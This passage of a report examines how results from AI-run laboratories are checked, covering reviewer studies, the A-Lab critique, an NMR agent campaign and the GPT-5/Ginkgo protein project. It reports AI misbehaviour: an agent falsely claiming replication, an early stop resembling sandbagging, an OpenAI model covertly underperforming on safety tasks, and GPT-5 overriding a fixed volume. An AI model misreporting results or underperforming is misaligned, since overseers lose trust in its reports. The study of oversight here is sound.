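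Four reviewers received only the paper and the code. Of their 21 findings, one matched an inserted error, an average of 0.25 errors per reviewer. The other four also had the full record of the run and an audit agent, an AI system that can search the record and rerun analyses. Of their 33 findings, 14 matched inserted errors, an average of 3.5 per reviewer. The unmatched findings in both groups may have been other real flaws or false alarms. The reviewers with the audit agent also used their own judgment. For example, one disputed an error the agent had reported, pointing to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim.

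Eight people is a very small sample, and the developers were testing their own tool. The task was also narrower than scientific review, since it was only to check whether the paper matched the record. If an instrument had given false readings and the paper had reported them faithfully, the paper would still have matched the record.

A larger exercise involved FARS, a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help. Tang, Sun and colleagues (*FARS*, 2026) recruited experienced volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. The volunteers could see the code, logs and raw output, and were told to check for invented results and similar problems. They reported such problems in 39 papers, or 28%. Only 47 reviews reported them, so at least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by just one reviewer, though some of those papers had only one reviewer. Nobody had planted errors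 in the papers, so it is unknown how many problems the volunteers missed.

The reviewers often disagreed. They gave identical ratings to 28% of the 95 papers with more than one review. For 4% of them, one reviewer gave the lowest possible rating and another gave the rating needed for acceptance.

### Scrutiny after publication

The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2023, and by January critics had posted a preprint describing systematic errors, according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*. The journal's reviewers had accepted the claim of new materials, but specialists who later examined the evidence rejected it. Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they traced the curves from the published graphs, rebuilt the X-ray patterns from them and tested whether known compounds would fit. They acknowledge that this gave them poorer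 data than the laboratory had.

Review before publication and scrutiny afterwards should therefore be judged separately. A journal reviewer typically reads only a finished account, which may reveal very little about AI-produced work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which an automated auditor looked for hidden faults of method, such as reporting only the best of many results. With the paper alone, its accuracy was 53.7%, little better than chance, but with the logs and code it rose to 81.5%, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Reviewers also need time to use that access. The four people who had an hour with a codebase did not have enough, whereas the A-Lab's critics had weeks and knew the chemistry.

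But scrutiny of this kind is rare, and nobody knows how many equally weak papers never receive it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note that journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand. Yet large projects that repeated published experiments reproduced only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A failed replication doesn't by itself justify a retraction, but the gap between the retraction and replication failure rates suggests that most doubtful results stay in the literature.

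Later scrutiny is also slow. The A-Lab had finished its 17-day campaign long before the critique appeared, so the critics could correct the published claim but not the choice of experiments. One co-author of the A-Lab paper, quoted in a Chemistry World opinion piece, agreed that people would have done the characterisation better and that "a human in the loop is still required".

### The reviewing load

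A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each result needs 5,000 hours to check 30,000 results from a closed-loop laboratory. Ten minutes is optimistic for a careful judgment. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that untrained reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript. At that pace, checking all 30,000 results would take about 54,500 hours, or 27 years of full-time work.

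Some theorists already have more AI-generated work than they can review. Gusev and Bernal Neira set language-model agents to work on optimisation and physical science, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Within a day, one run produced more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. They estimate that reviewing everything would take them months.

People can therefore check only some of the results, such as a random sample. Checking 1% of the 30,000 results takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. If a fault spoils a fraction *f* of the results and a reviewer recognises a spoiled result with probability *d*, the chance of noticing the fault in *n* results is 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. If the fault spoils one result in a hundred, a perfect reviewer who checks 300 results has a 95% chance of noticing it. A reviewer who recognises only 30% of faults, as in the BMJ trial, has a 59% chance.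 Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors, even though one of them may be in a record-breaking score that the laboratory is about to announce. If only three of the 30,000 results are false, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 3%.

Reviewers could instead check only the final claims. If the campaign ends with 40 claims, a reviewer who spends 109 minutes on each needs about 73 hours. This catches the false record if the reviewer recognises it. It misses every mistake that made a good candidate look bad, because the optimiser dropped that candidate and nobody made a claim about it. For example, if the software missed a peak and recorded a yield of zero, the reviewer would never see that result.

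Reviewers can also check measurements that the software flags as unusual. In Liu's microscopes, if the analysis assumes that a signal has one peak and the material produces two, the system keeps that measurement out of the model's training data and holds it for separate review. This lets reviewers spend their limited time on results the software cannot handle. However, the software does not flag errors that look normal, such as a constant shift in every reading.

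### When a fallible reviewer still helps

A reviewer who misses 70% of errors can still be useful. Suppose that automatic checks let through 10% of faulty results. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, the reviewer catches 30% of what remains, and 7% of the faulty results survive both checks. But if the reviewer misses every fault that the software misses, the figure stays at 10%, even if the reviewer catches many other errors. The reviewer's added value therefore depends on how often they catch faults that the software missed, which the BMJ trial did not measure.

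The chemists who examined the A-Lab's work met this condition well. The software had relied on a numerical fit to the expected material, while the chemists looked at the patterns themselves and compared them with compounds they knew. They also had no stake in the laboratory's success.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI system's suggested ratings, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this deference automation bias, and adds that users of automated systems also overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A laboratory that shows its reviewers the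 software's verdict first may therefore lose much of the independence it wants from them.

Reviewers can also lose independence by using similar AI tools. In the FARS exercise, 74.5% of the reviews involved a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising. At ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, a detection company flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). Adding more models is a poor substitute for adding a different kind of reviewer. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

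Human review adds most when the reviewer sees the raw readout before the software's conclusion and knows something that the software does not. Expertise alone cannot make up for missing evidence. An outside expert given only the camera readings from the food-colouring robot would have had no reason to doubt them. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes the general point that the strength of a human check depends on which layer of the system the reviewer can observe.

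## The case for dividing the checking between machines and people

If a reviewer's value depends on what they can see, it makes little sense to send every check to the same person, so the middle position divides the checks between machines and people. An experiment settles whether something happened, such as whether the yeast grew or the powder conducted. Controls, replicates and measurements by a different method test whether the measurement was sound, and software can arrange most of them. People choose the aim, judge the hazards and decide whether the evidence supports the claim the laboratory wants to publish.

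A robot can run a blank sample with every batch for months, which protects against a drifting instrument better than any amount of human review could. But blank samples can't show that the laboratory is making the wrong thing.

### A ranking of checks

Much of the reasoning behind this position comes from *Autonomous Research Agents*, which ranks eight kinds of check based on whether passing means the claim is true and whether a system could pass without being right.

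| Rank | Check | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof, verified by a proof assistant | The formal statement may not match the idea it was meant to express |
| 2 | Tests that a computer can run | A correct number can come from a wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | The instruments may not detect the feature that matters |
| 4 | Cited sources | A genuine source may not support the conclusion |
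| 5 | Substitute score or trained checking model | The system may learn to exploit the checker |
| 6 | Judgment of a human expert | The system may mislead the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | The agents may share a mistake or collude |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The model may favour its own work |

Physical experiments rank three places above human experts because checks are ranked by how independent they are of the system under test. This doesn't mean that a laboratory should always believe the instrument over the chemist. The ranking applies to single claims, so different claims from one system can have different ranks. In the survey's example of an agent that runs a telescope, follow-up observations test the agent's choice of object, but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of the object's spectrum. The A-Lab's results divide similarly into measured X-ray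 patterns and the software's identification of the materials. The survey warns that a well-tested result can lend credibility to an untested interpretation reported beside it.

The survey therefore concludes that automated laboratories shift the verification problem but do not eliminate it. In one example, a laboratory varies the composition and processing of thin films to improve how well they carry charge. The measurement from each film takes precedence over the model's prediction, but it cannot show that the same relationship holds outside the tested range or that the measured quantity tracks the property people care about. Another laboratory stabilised an unusual form of bismuth oxide at room temperature, using spectroscopy to detect the change and structural measurements to identify the product. Such a laboratory can still misidentify a material if none of its instruments responds to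 the distinguishing feature. A language-model agent can also run a reaction correctly, obtain a real measurement and then invent the reason the reaction worked.

### Two audits of existing systems

The survey also audited what existing systems disclose. Its search found 125 candidate papers, 35 of which met the criteria, and the audit covers 24 runnable systems described in those 35. Twenty of the 24 (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Sixteen (67%) disclose how their reported results were selected, and nine (38%) report checking whether their ideas are new.

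People take part at some point in 21 of the systems (88%), but supplying the research topic was enough to count, so the figure is weak evidence of human review.

Nine of the 24 systems use their results to choose the next step. Seven of these choose it using an internal score or similar automatic measure, and the released material for an eighth does not show how the feedback works. The ninth, CAMEO, uses its physical measurements. People also made and tested a battery material proposed by a system called ChatBattery, but that experiment confirmed the final candidate and did not guide the search.

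These percentages mostly describe computational research. Nineteen of the 24 systems work on AI and machine learning, and the survey included the other five, from fields such as chemistry and materials, for contrast. The figures for released code are the most reliable. When a second person recoded ten systems from their abstracts, they agreed with the original coding on 90% of the judgments about released material, but only 60% of those about novelty checks and 50% of those about autonomy.

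Xu and colleagues mapped 28 workflows, 26 of them physical. Three reported an orthogonal measurement, ten reported a repeat or another follow-up test, and none reported both. Eleven reported neither, and the coding leaves the remaining four unresolved. One of the three with an orthogonal measurement is Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for others to test and is not a physical workflow, so only two of the 26 physical workflows reported one.

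The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Eight of the 11 workflows without a reported check steer microscopes, beamlines, Mars rovers or ocean vehicles, and mainly decide where or how to measure. The map also lists no follow-up for the robot scientists, although King's team confirmed Adam's lysine genes with purified proteins. Xu and colleagues assigned the codes themselves and did not measure whether other people would assign the same ones. They also caution that a missing report does not mean an experiment failed. Even so, the map lists no workflow with both a repeat and a different kind of measurement, the combination that the middle position recommends.

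Confirmation takes machine time that the laboratory could use for new experiments. In a simple model of this trade-off by Xu and colleagues, a laboratory has *N* trials and reserves *K* for confirmation. Each of the other *N* − *K* trials produces a promising candidate with probability *γ*. If *C* is the number of candidates, the laboratory can test only min(*C*, *K*) of them, so the best *K* maximizes the average of min(*C*, *K*). With 100 trials and *γ* = 0.1, the best plan reserves 13 trials and tests 8.6 candidates on average.

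The best *K* does not depend on the share of candidates that are false, because a higher share reduces the number of true confirmations by the same factor for every *K*. The model assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be real and that a confirmation takes as many resources as any other trial, but an orthogonal measurement on a scarce instrument could take far more.

### The experimental-physics campaigns

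*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of this division. Its framework, developed by physicists mostly at the University of Maryland, lets an agent work for hours or days on a goal that a researcher has approved.

The researcher makes most of the decisions before the loop starts. The agent interviews the researcher about the goal, the physical constraints and the time available, and the researcher approves a plan and a metric. The framework then freezes the goal and the scoring program so the agent cannot alter either. The framework also tests the scoring program on known controls and runs a baseline experiment with a known result.

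In each round the agent proposes a change, tests it, interprets the outcome and records what it learned. When a test uses real equipment, a fixed program first rejects any request that omits a setting or exceeds the limits agreed with the researcher. The laboratory's existing control software then runs the instrument, and the data must pass a quality check before they receive a score. The researcher must approve any harmful or irreversible action.

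The researcher also sets how strictly the system checks a new best result. The options include automatic tests and a review by either the agent itself or an independent agent. These differ greatly in strength, and the survey ranks automatic tests second and a model's opinion of its own work last. Each best result carries a label stating how the system checked it, and a script prevents a refuted result from becoming the new best.

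In one campaign, the agent set up a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which identifies atomic nuclei by the radio frequencies at which they respond in a magnetic field. This spectrometer uses defects in a diamond to detect hydrogen in less than a nanolitre of water. The agent received safety limits, basic facts about the apparatus and a list of eight steps, but no working settings. It had 36 hours to find them and then measure the hydrogen frequency as precisely as possible.

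The score was 1/(*σ*√*T*), where *T* is the length of the experiment in hours and *σ* is the uncertainty in the frequency. Each scored experiment consisted of *n* consecutive blocks of data, and *σ* was max(*e*, *s*)/√*n*, where *e* is the average uncertainty that the analysis calculated for a block and *s* is the observed scatter between blocks. Because the formula uses the larger of the two, the agent's score doesn't improve when a few blocks happen to agree closely, but it does fall when the apparatus drifts. At the final settings, the average scatter was 4.5 Hz and the average calculated uncertainty was 3.0 Hz, so drift lowered the score.

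The agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours without supervision. It detected hydrogen after 61 minutes. Twelve minutes later it had run a control without the microwave pumping that strengthens the signal, which confirmed that detection depended on the pumping. Thirty-four of the experiments received a score, and the best measured the frequency to within 0.97 Hz in ten minutes. Reed and colleagues estimate that setting up the same apparatus by hand takes an expert about ten hours of focused attention.

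An independent audit of the agent's claims then rescored all 34 experiments from the raw data and got the same best result, but rejected the agent's claim that this result had been replicated. The agent had run ten experiments at identical settings, with uncertainties from 0.97 to 2.1 Hz, and the best was the only one without excess drift. The researchers therefore report the median, 1.47 Hz, alongside the best result. The audit exposed the false claim by comparing the agent's words with the full set of results. The instrument and the score would not have exposed it, because both had worked as intended.

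People contributed more in other campaigns. During a six-day campaign to design a microwave device in simulation, the researchers twice corrected the agent's physics. In a simulated search for sequences of control pulses, the agent stopped making progress until someone told it to consult the literature, which led to the largest single improvement. The score used in that search did not account for random variation between the spins, and when the researchers added a modest amount, the sequence with the best final score did worse than a published one.

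Reed and colleagues found that checking the agents' work has generally replaced technical work as the slowest part of a project. They have not measured how much their framework improves results. An agent operated live equipment in only one of the six case studies, the NMR campaign. That campaign shows that the division of labour can work in a laboratory whose researchers know the apparatus well, but not how well it would work elsewhere.

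### What no result can decide

A reaction that makes a poison can have an excellent yield, so measuring the yield does not show whether the laboratory should have made it. Xu and colleagues distinguish this kind of danger from equipment accidents. An interlock, which blocks a machine from entering a hazardous state, can stop a robot arm but not an agent that gives someone a dangerous protocol as text. Xu and colleagues therefore want laboratories to record which biological requests are in scope, when a request must go to a person, and who is accountable for releasing information.

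Irreversible steps raise a different problem, because an experiment shows what a step does only after the machine has taken it. Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", which widens a system's powers only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that it can detect failures and recover from them safely, and that people can trace and control what it does. They also separate competence from authority, since a model's permissions may not match its ability. By this reasoning, an agent that has shown its competence in a hundred successful experiments would still need permission to use up the last of a rare sample.

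Software can enforce limits for hazards that people have foreseen, but Xu and colleagues point out that it cannot guard against hazards missing from its model of the laboratory. A person may overlook those too, so the argument for human sign-off depends as much on responsibility as on accuracy.

Results also give little evidence of whether an agent held back effort. An agent that avoids the promising experiments can leave an accurate record of an unproductive search. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research tasks. In the NMR campaign, the agent declared its search complete after 17 of its 36 hours, and the audit found that it had stopped lengthening one time interval while the score was still improving. Reed and colleagues give no sign that this was deliberate, and they describe stopping early as a common failure. But a deliberate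 stop would have left the same readings. Testing longer intervals would show what the agent missed but wouldn't explain why it stopped.

### Whether people keep looking

Critics object that people who must approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. The middle position is vulnerable to this objection because it leaves the most consequential decisions to people and assumes they will pay attention.

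Most of the evidence comes from office and programming software. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions as they arose approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Some participants may not have recognised the problem, so the result doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In others, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

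According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers may lose the skills they need, and that review can weaken long before anything visibly fails.

Supporters reply that a laboratory should ask people for approval less often. According to the Singapore document, Microsoft wants agents to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation only when it is hard to reverse. The NMR campaign took a similar approach, in which limits were agreed beforehand and no one approved the 151 experiments individually.

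However, rules set in advance are not always safer. In the permission experiment's first randomised sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They also wrote general permissions, whereas a physicist who caps the energy of a pulse sets a number that software can enforce exactly.

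Laboratories can also test the reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. It also recommends moving people between tasks and not letting anyone approve a result they benefit from. Planted errors are needed because a log of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer studied each item or approved it without reading. *Autonomous Research Agents* similarly criticizes developers of research agents for rarely measuring whether the human check works.

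These measures address much of the objection to constant approvals. They help less with checking the final claim, where even an alert reviewer may miss an error, as most reviewers in the BMJ trial did.

### The questions in dispute

The three positions largely agree that people should set the aims. How much else a laboratory can hand over depends on five questions of fact:

- Are the readouts sound? If controls reveal most instrument faults, machines can check the measurements. If many faults leave the controls looking normal, someone needs to examine the raw data.
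- Does the software read them correctly? If not, a sound measurement can still lead to a false claim.
- Can an agent raise the score without improving what the score stands for? Freezing a metric stops the agent from editing it, but not from exploiting what it leaves out.
- Is the right explanation among those under test? An experiment can reject every candidate in the hypothesis space without suggesting the one that is missing.
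- Do agents change course when results contradict them? If they don't, even a perfect measurement corrects nothing.

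## Who corrected what in GPT-5's protein experiments

The protein project that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 is relevant to several of these questions because its paper records errors and changes as well as the final result. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston ran them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues say that people's part in the laboratory work was mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their own account shows people doing much more. All of them work or have worked for the two companies, which funded the project.

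### The goal and the plates

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, in this case *E. coli*, and keep the extract, which still contains the machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins. They add DNA encoding the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The project used superfolder green fluorescent protein, which glows, so its brightness gives an estimate of the yield.

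The goal was to reduce the cost of ingredients per gram of protein, through either cheaper ingredients or a higher yield. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, held the record at $698 a gram, with a mixture that costs $1,676 a litre and yields about 2.4 grams of protein per litre.

Each of GPT-5's designs filled a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A design specified 78 mixtures with four replicates each, which took up 312 wells. Another 48 held standards, which are known amounts of purified protein that let the software convert brightness into grams per litre. The remaining 24 held positive controls, which should make protein, and negative controls, which should not. Each reaction was 20 µL. The procedure fixed the amounts of cell extract, DNA and a basic buffer, which together made up 9 µL, and GPT-5 chose what went into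 the other 11 µL.

Software checked each of GPT-5's designs against a schema, or set of rules, before the robots could run it. The software rejected any design with the wrong layout, too few replicates, a reagent not in stock or a volume the machines could not dispense. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail these checks.

### The six rounds

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from 0 to 5. In round 0, GPT-5 had no example mixtures or earlier results and relied on what it had learned in training.

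| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main changes | How the team chose among valid designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Staff changed several reagent stocks | Scores from a language-model critic |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 | Scores from a language-model critic |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added reagents that GPT-5 had suggested | Scores from a language-model critic |
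| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA and cell extract, the rival team's paper, internet access, analysis tools and fuller data | At random |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 | At random |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring designs | Scores from a rubric written by experts |

Until round 3, the only data GPT-5 received from the experiments were protein yields, so it had little information about the actual conditions behind a poor yield. From then on, it also received the raw brightness readings, the yields of the controls, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and the time each plate had spent in the incubator. The incubation time mattered because the intended 20 hours sometimes stretched to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and some plates were instead shaken for six hours.

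The paper gives two sets of totals. The six rounds used 480 plates and tested 29,527 mixtures, while the whole project used 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures, producing almost 150,000 data points. The main text does not explain what the other 100 or so plates and roughly 6,500 mixtures were for. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the larger totals to the six rounds. The mixtures listed round by round add up to 28,008, rather than 29,527. The whole campaign took six months, and the two months reported by Scientific American cover only rounds 3 to 5.

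The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the published mixture. It also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39.

### Who found and fixed the problems

| Error or improvement | Experimental results | Software schema | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates varied by more than 40% | Exposed the variation, which GPT-5 noted | No reported role | Changed reagent stocks, after which the median was 17% |
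| Designs the robots could not run | Not needed | Rejected them before they ran | Wrote the rules |
| A plate with too much liquid in its wells | No reported role | Missed it, then blocked repeats | Found it and updated the rules |
| A plate containing only glucose and ribose | Showed no protein | Missed it | Traced it to a unit error in GPT-5's code |
| Useful reagents missing from the list | Tested them once they were available | Limited GPT-5 to reagents on the list | Bought them at GPT-5's suggestion |
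| DNA and cell extract that could be better | No reported role | No reported role | Replaced the DNA design and improved the extract |
| The rival team's knowledge | Tested mixtures that drew on it | No reported role | Supplied the paper at round 3 |
| Proportions of the chosen ingredients | Guided GPT-5's next designs | Kept volumes within limits | Set the goal and the fixed ingredients |

In early plates, the standard deviation between replicates was more than 40% of the mean. GPT-5 criticised this in its laboratory notebook, a written record of its analysis and plans. Ginkgo's staff then tested the reagent stocks by hand, checking for solids and for poor transfers by the dispenser, which moves droplets with sound. They diluted three stocks so the machine could transfer them more accurately, made the tyrosine solution more alkaline to keep it dissolved, and switched to a maltodextrin with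 shorter chains. The results revealed the problem, but GPT-5 could not have solved it by choosing different proportions of the same faulty stocks.

GPT-5 contributed more to the choice of reagents. It requested so many additions in its notebooks that the team had it rank them, then bought the ones on sale. Several ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5 suggested replacing nucleoside triphosphates, expensive building blocks for RNA, with cheaper monophosphates. It proposed this before it received the rival paper, in which the same substitution was central. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, considers this some of the study's strongest evidence that GPT-5 did more than adjust quantities. But it is weaker evidence of correction by experiment, because some older published recipes already used monophosphates and GPT-5 may have known of them from its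 training.

The designs for both flawed plates had passed the schema. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, which pushed the total above 20 µL. Joy Jiao of OpenAI appears to have described the same plate to Scientific American, saying that GPT-5 had set the volume of water to a negative number. She said technicians saw the problem and ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume, whereas Smith and colleagues write that they discovered both flaws after the plates had run. Neither Jiao nor Smith and colleagues say that the yields exposed the mistake, and a slightly overfilled well could easily have given a believable result.

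The error in the second plate was easier to catch. GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand, so each well received only glucose and ribose and made no protein. Someone still had to recognise that the zero readings came from a problem with the plate rather than with its 78 recipes.

Smith and colleagues cite the two plates as evidence that hallucinations were rare, at less than 1% of executed designs. The schema had already removed designs that broke its rules, so the figure is the error rate of GPT-5 and the schema together. It also includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

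### How much credit the loop deserves

The largest improvement came in round 3, when GPT-5 gained a computer, internet access, analysis software, more data and the rival team's paper. In the same round, staff introduced the new DNA and the improved extract together, extended the list of reagents and stopped using the critic's scores. As The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out, these combined changes make the gains hard to attribute. The team could have measured the effect of the new materials by rerunning the best round 2 mixtures with the new DNA and extract, but the paper includes no such comparison.

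Rounds 1 and 4 provide better evidence that the results helped. In round 1, GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures with similar yields while testing fewer than a quarter as many mixtures as in round 0, so more attempts would not explain the improvement. Round 4 improved on both cost and yield with much the same tools as round 3. But neither round had a comparison group, such as designs from a copy of GPT-5 that had not seen the results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) notes that some language-model agents choose the same experiments when shuffled results replace the true ones, and Smith and colleagues report no such test of GPT-5.

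The rival paper may have contributed a great deal to the new recipe. Michael Jewett, who led the rival team, told *Nature* that the recipe was "broadly similar" to his own and that it was difficult to know how much his laboratory's work had contributed, according to Buntz. The $422 mixture replaces one of the monophosphates, GMP, with guanine and ribose. Olsen and colleagues had already reported that this substitution did not reduce yield. They had used statistical design, machine learning and expert judgment to reach their own recipe after testing 1,231 mixtures, about 4% of the number in GPT-5's six rounds. They write that adding and removing ingredients during the process was key, and that computational predictions with a fixed list of ingredients were not enough.

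The published figures give a rough breakdown of the $276 saving. Multiplying cost per gram by yield puts the new mixture at about $1,283 a litre, compared with $1,676 for the rival's. The higher yield alone, at the old price per litre, would have cut the cost from $698 to $551 a gram. Cheaper reagents saved another $21. The remaining $108, about two-fifths of the total, came from using less cell extract and DNA, the two ingredients that dominate the cost. The rival recipe contains 30% extract and 8.7 nanomolar DNA, while Ginkgo's standard procedure uses 25% and 5 nanomolar. GPT-5 did not normally choose those amounts, but it deserves some credit for this part of the saving, because using less of the expensive ingredients helps only if the rest of the mixture keeps the yield high.

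### The benchmark from another laboratory

The $698 figure came from the literature. Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices as the rival team, which makes the ingredient costs comparable, but they did not report making the rival mixture and measuring it beside their own. Yields can change a lot between laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues remade nine earlier recipes under the same conditions, one yield fell from a published 4.0 grams per litre to 1.01, another fell from 1.3 to 0.46, and a third rose from 0.7 to 1.11.

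Yields from Olsen and colleagues' own recipe varied less between laboratories. Three laboratories that prepared their own reagents and extracts came within about 9% of one another. GPT-5's 27% advantage is well above that and more than twice the standard deviation of either team's replicates, so it probably isn't random scatter. A difference in calibration could still account for some of it, because Ginkgo compared brightness with purified protein it had made, while Olsen and colleagues calibrated their measurements by how much radioactive leucine the protein had taken up. Replicates would not reveal such a difference. Running both mixtures side by side with the same extract, DNA and standards would have removed most of the doubt.

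### A language model as reviewer

In rounds 0 to 2, the team also tried having a second language model review the plan in the role of a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory. This model criticised each design and GPT-5's reasons for it, and the team used its scores to decide which designs to run.

The critic's scores did not demonstrably help the team pick better designs. Top mixtures came from both low-scoring and high-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, when the team chose at random among designs that had passed the schema. The critic may still have been useful, because many other things changed along with the selection method. In round 5, the team instead graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts, to encourage thorough analysis and varied mixtures. Yields rose sharply, but the round had no randomly chosen group for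 comparison, so it is unclear whether the rubric was the reason.

People still did part of the interpretation. After round 5, GPT-5 summarised the lessons of the last three rounds with human guidance, and the team checked its claims against their own calculations of the median yields. For example, GPT-5 claimed that spermidine, a cheap additive, raises yield by stabilising nucleic acids and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. In round 5, mixtures with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without.

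Smith and colleagues say such explanations are plausible but need further experiments. GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine, and those mixtures may have been better in other ways. The $422 mixture contains no spermidine. Olsen and colleagues also found that adding spermidine alone did not improve the yield of their simplest recipe. Comparing pairs of mixtures that differ only in spermidine would test the claim directly.

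### Plates, tubes and other proteins

GPT-5 searched for good mixtures in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people prepared by hand. The vessel matters because these reactions need oxygen. A reaction in a tube has about five times the surface-to-volume ratio of one in a 384-well plate, and a reaction in the intermediate 96-well plates has about three times the ratio. In a small bioreactor, Olsen and colleagues raised their recipe's yield by 45% by switching the gas supply from 20% to 100% oxygen.

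The table compares the six finalists, labelled here in order of their cost in tubes. Yields are in grams per litre, with standard deviations.

| Mixture | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes | Yield in 96-well plates | Yield in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 ± 0.27 | 0.86 ± 0.24 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
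| D | $446 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 1.31 ± 0.33 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 1.28 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 ± 0.27 | 2.00 ± 0.49 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |
| Rival recipe | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | Not reported | About 0.25 |

Mixture A had the lowest cost per gram of protein in tubes but gave the least protein of the six in both kinds of plate. The ingredients of all six cost roughly $1,300 a litre, so the cost per gram depends almost entirely on yield. At the yields measured in 384-well plates, protein from mixture A would cost about $4,400 a gram and protein from mixture E about $1,650. A laboratory that relied only on plate results would have chosen E or C over A, the mixture that produced the headline result.

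People made the comparison possible by retesting some of the mixtures in tubes. After round 3, the team grouped the best mixtures by composition and selected a varied, low-cost set to retest. Smith and colleagues say that GPT-5 received the results from the 96-well plates but do not mention giving it those from the tubes. The plate readings could still be correct, since a mixture can yield little in a plate and a lot in a tube, but they did not measure the same thing as the $422 figure.

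The error bars make parts of the ranking uncertain. In 384-well plates, E's standard deviation is about three-quarters of its mean, even with eight replicates, so E may not be better than C, D or F. A's last place is more secure because its replicates hardly varied. In tubes, A, B and C are effectively tied. If A's true yield were one standard deviation lower, it would cost about $468 a gram instead of $422, level with E and F. Smith and colleagues estimated the rival's figure for 384-well plates from a published graph, so their claim that mixture C beats it by 188% in those plates rests on an approximate benchmark and a very uncertain measurement.

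A recipe that works well for a fluorescent protein may work poorly for others. The team tried mixture E on twelve other proteins, and six were visible on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size. A more sensitive test, which detects a small tag attached to each protein, detected nine of the twelve. The paper does not report results for the rival recipe on the same proteins, so the experiment doesn't show which recipe is more widely useful. OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement still has to be shown for other proteins and other cell-free systems.

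Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the *CFPS Economy kit*, whose reagent mix came from the campaign. The company advertises yields of over 1 gram per litre and over 40% more protein per dollar than its standard kit. The second figure compares two of Ginkgo's own products, so it doesn't independently confirm the 40% saving over the rival recipe.

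## When the instrument is wrong

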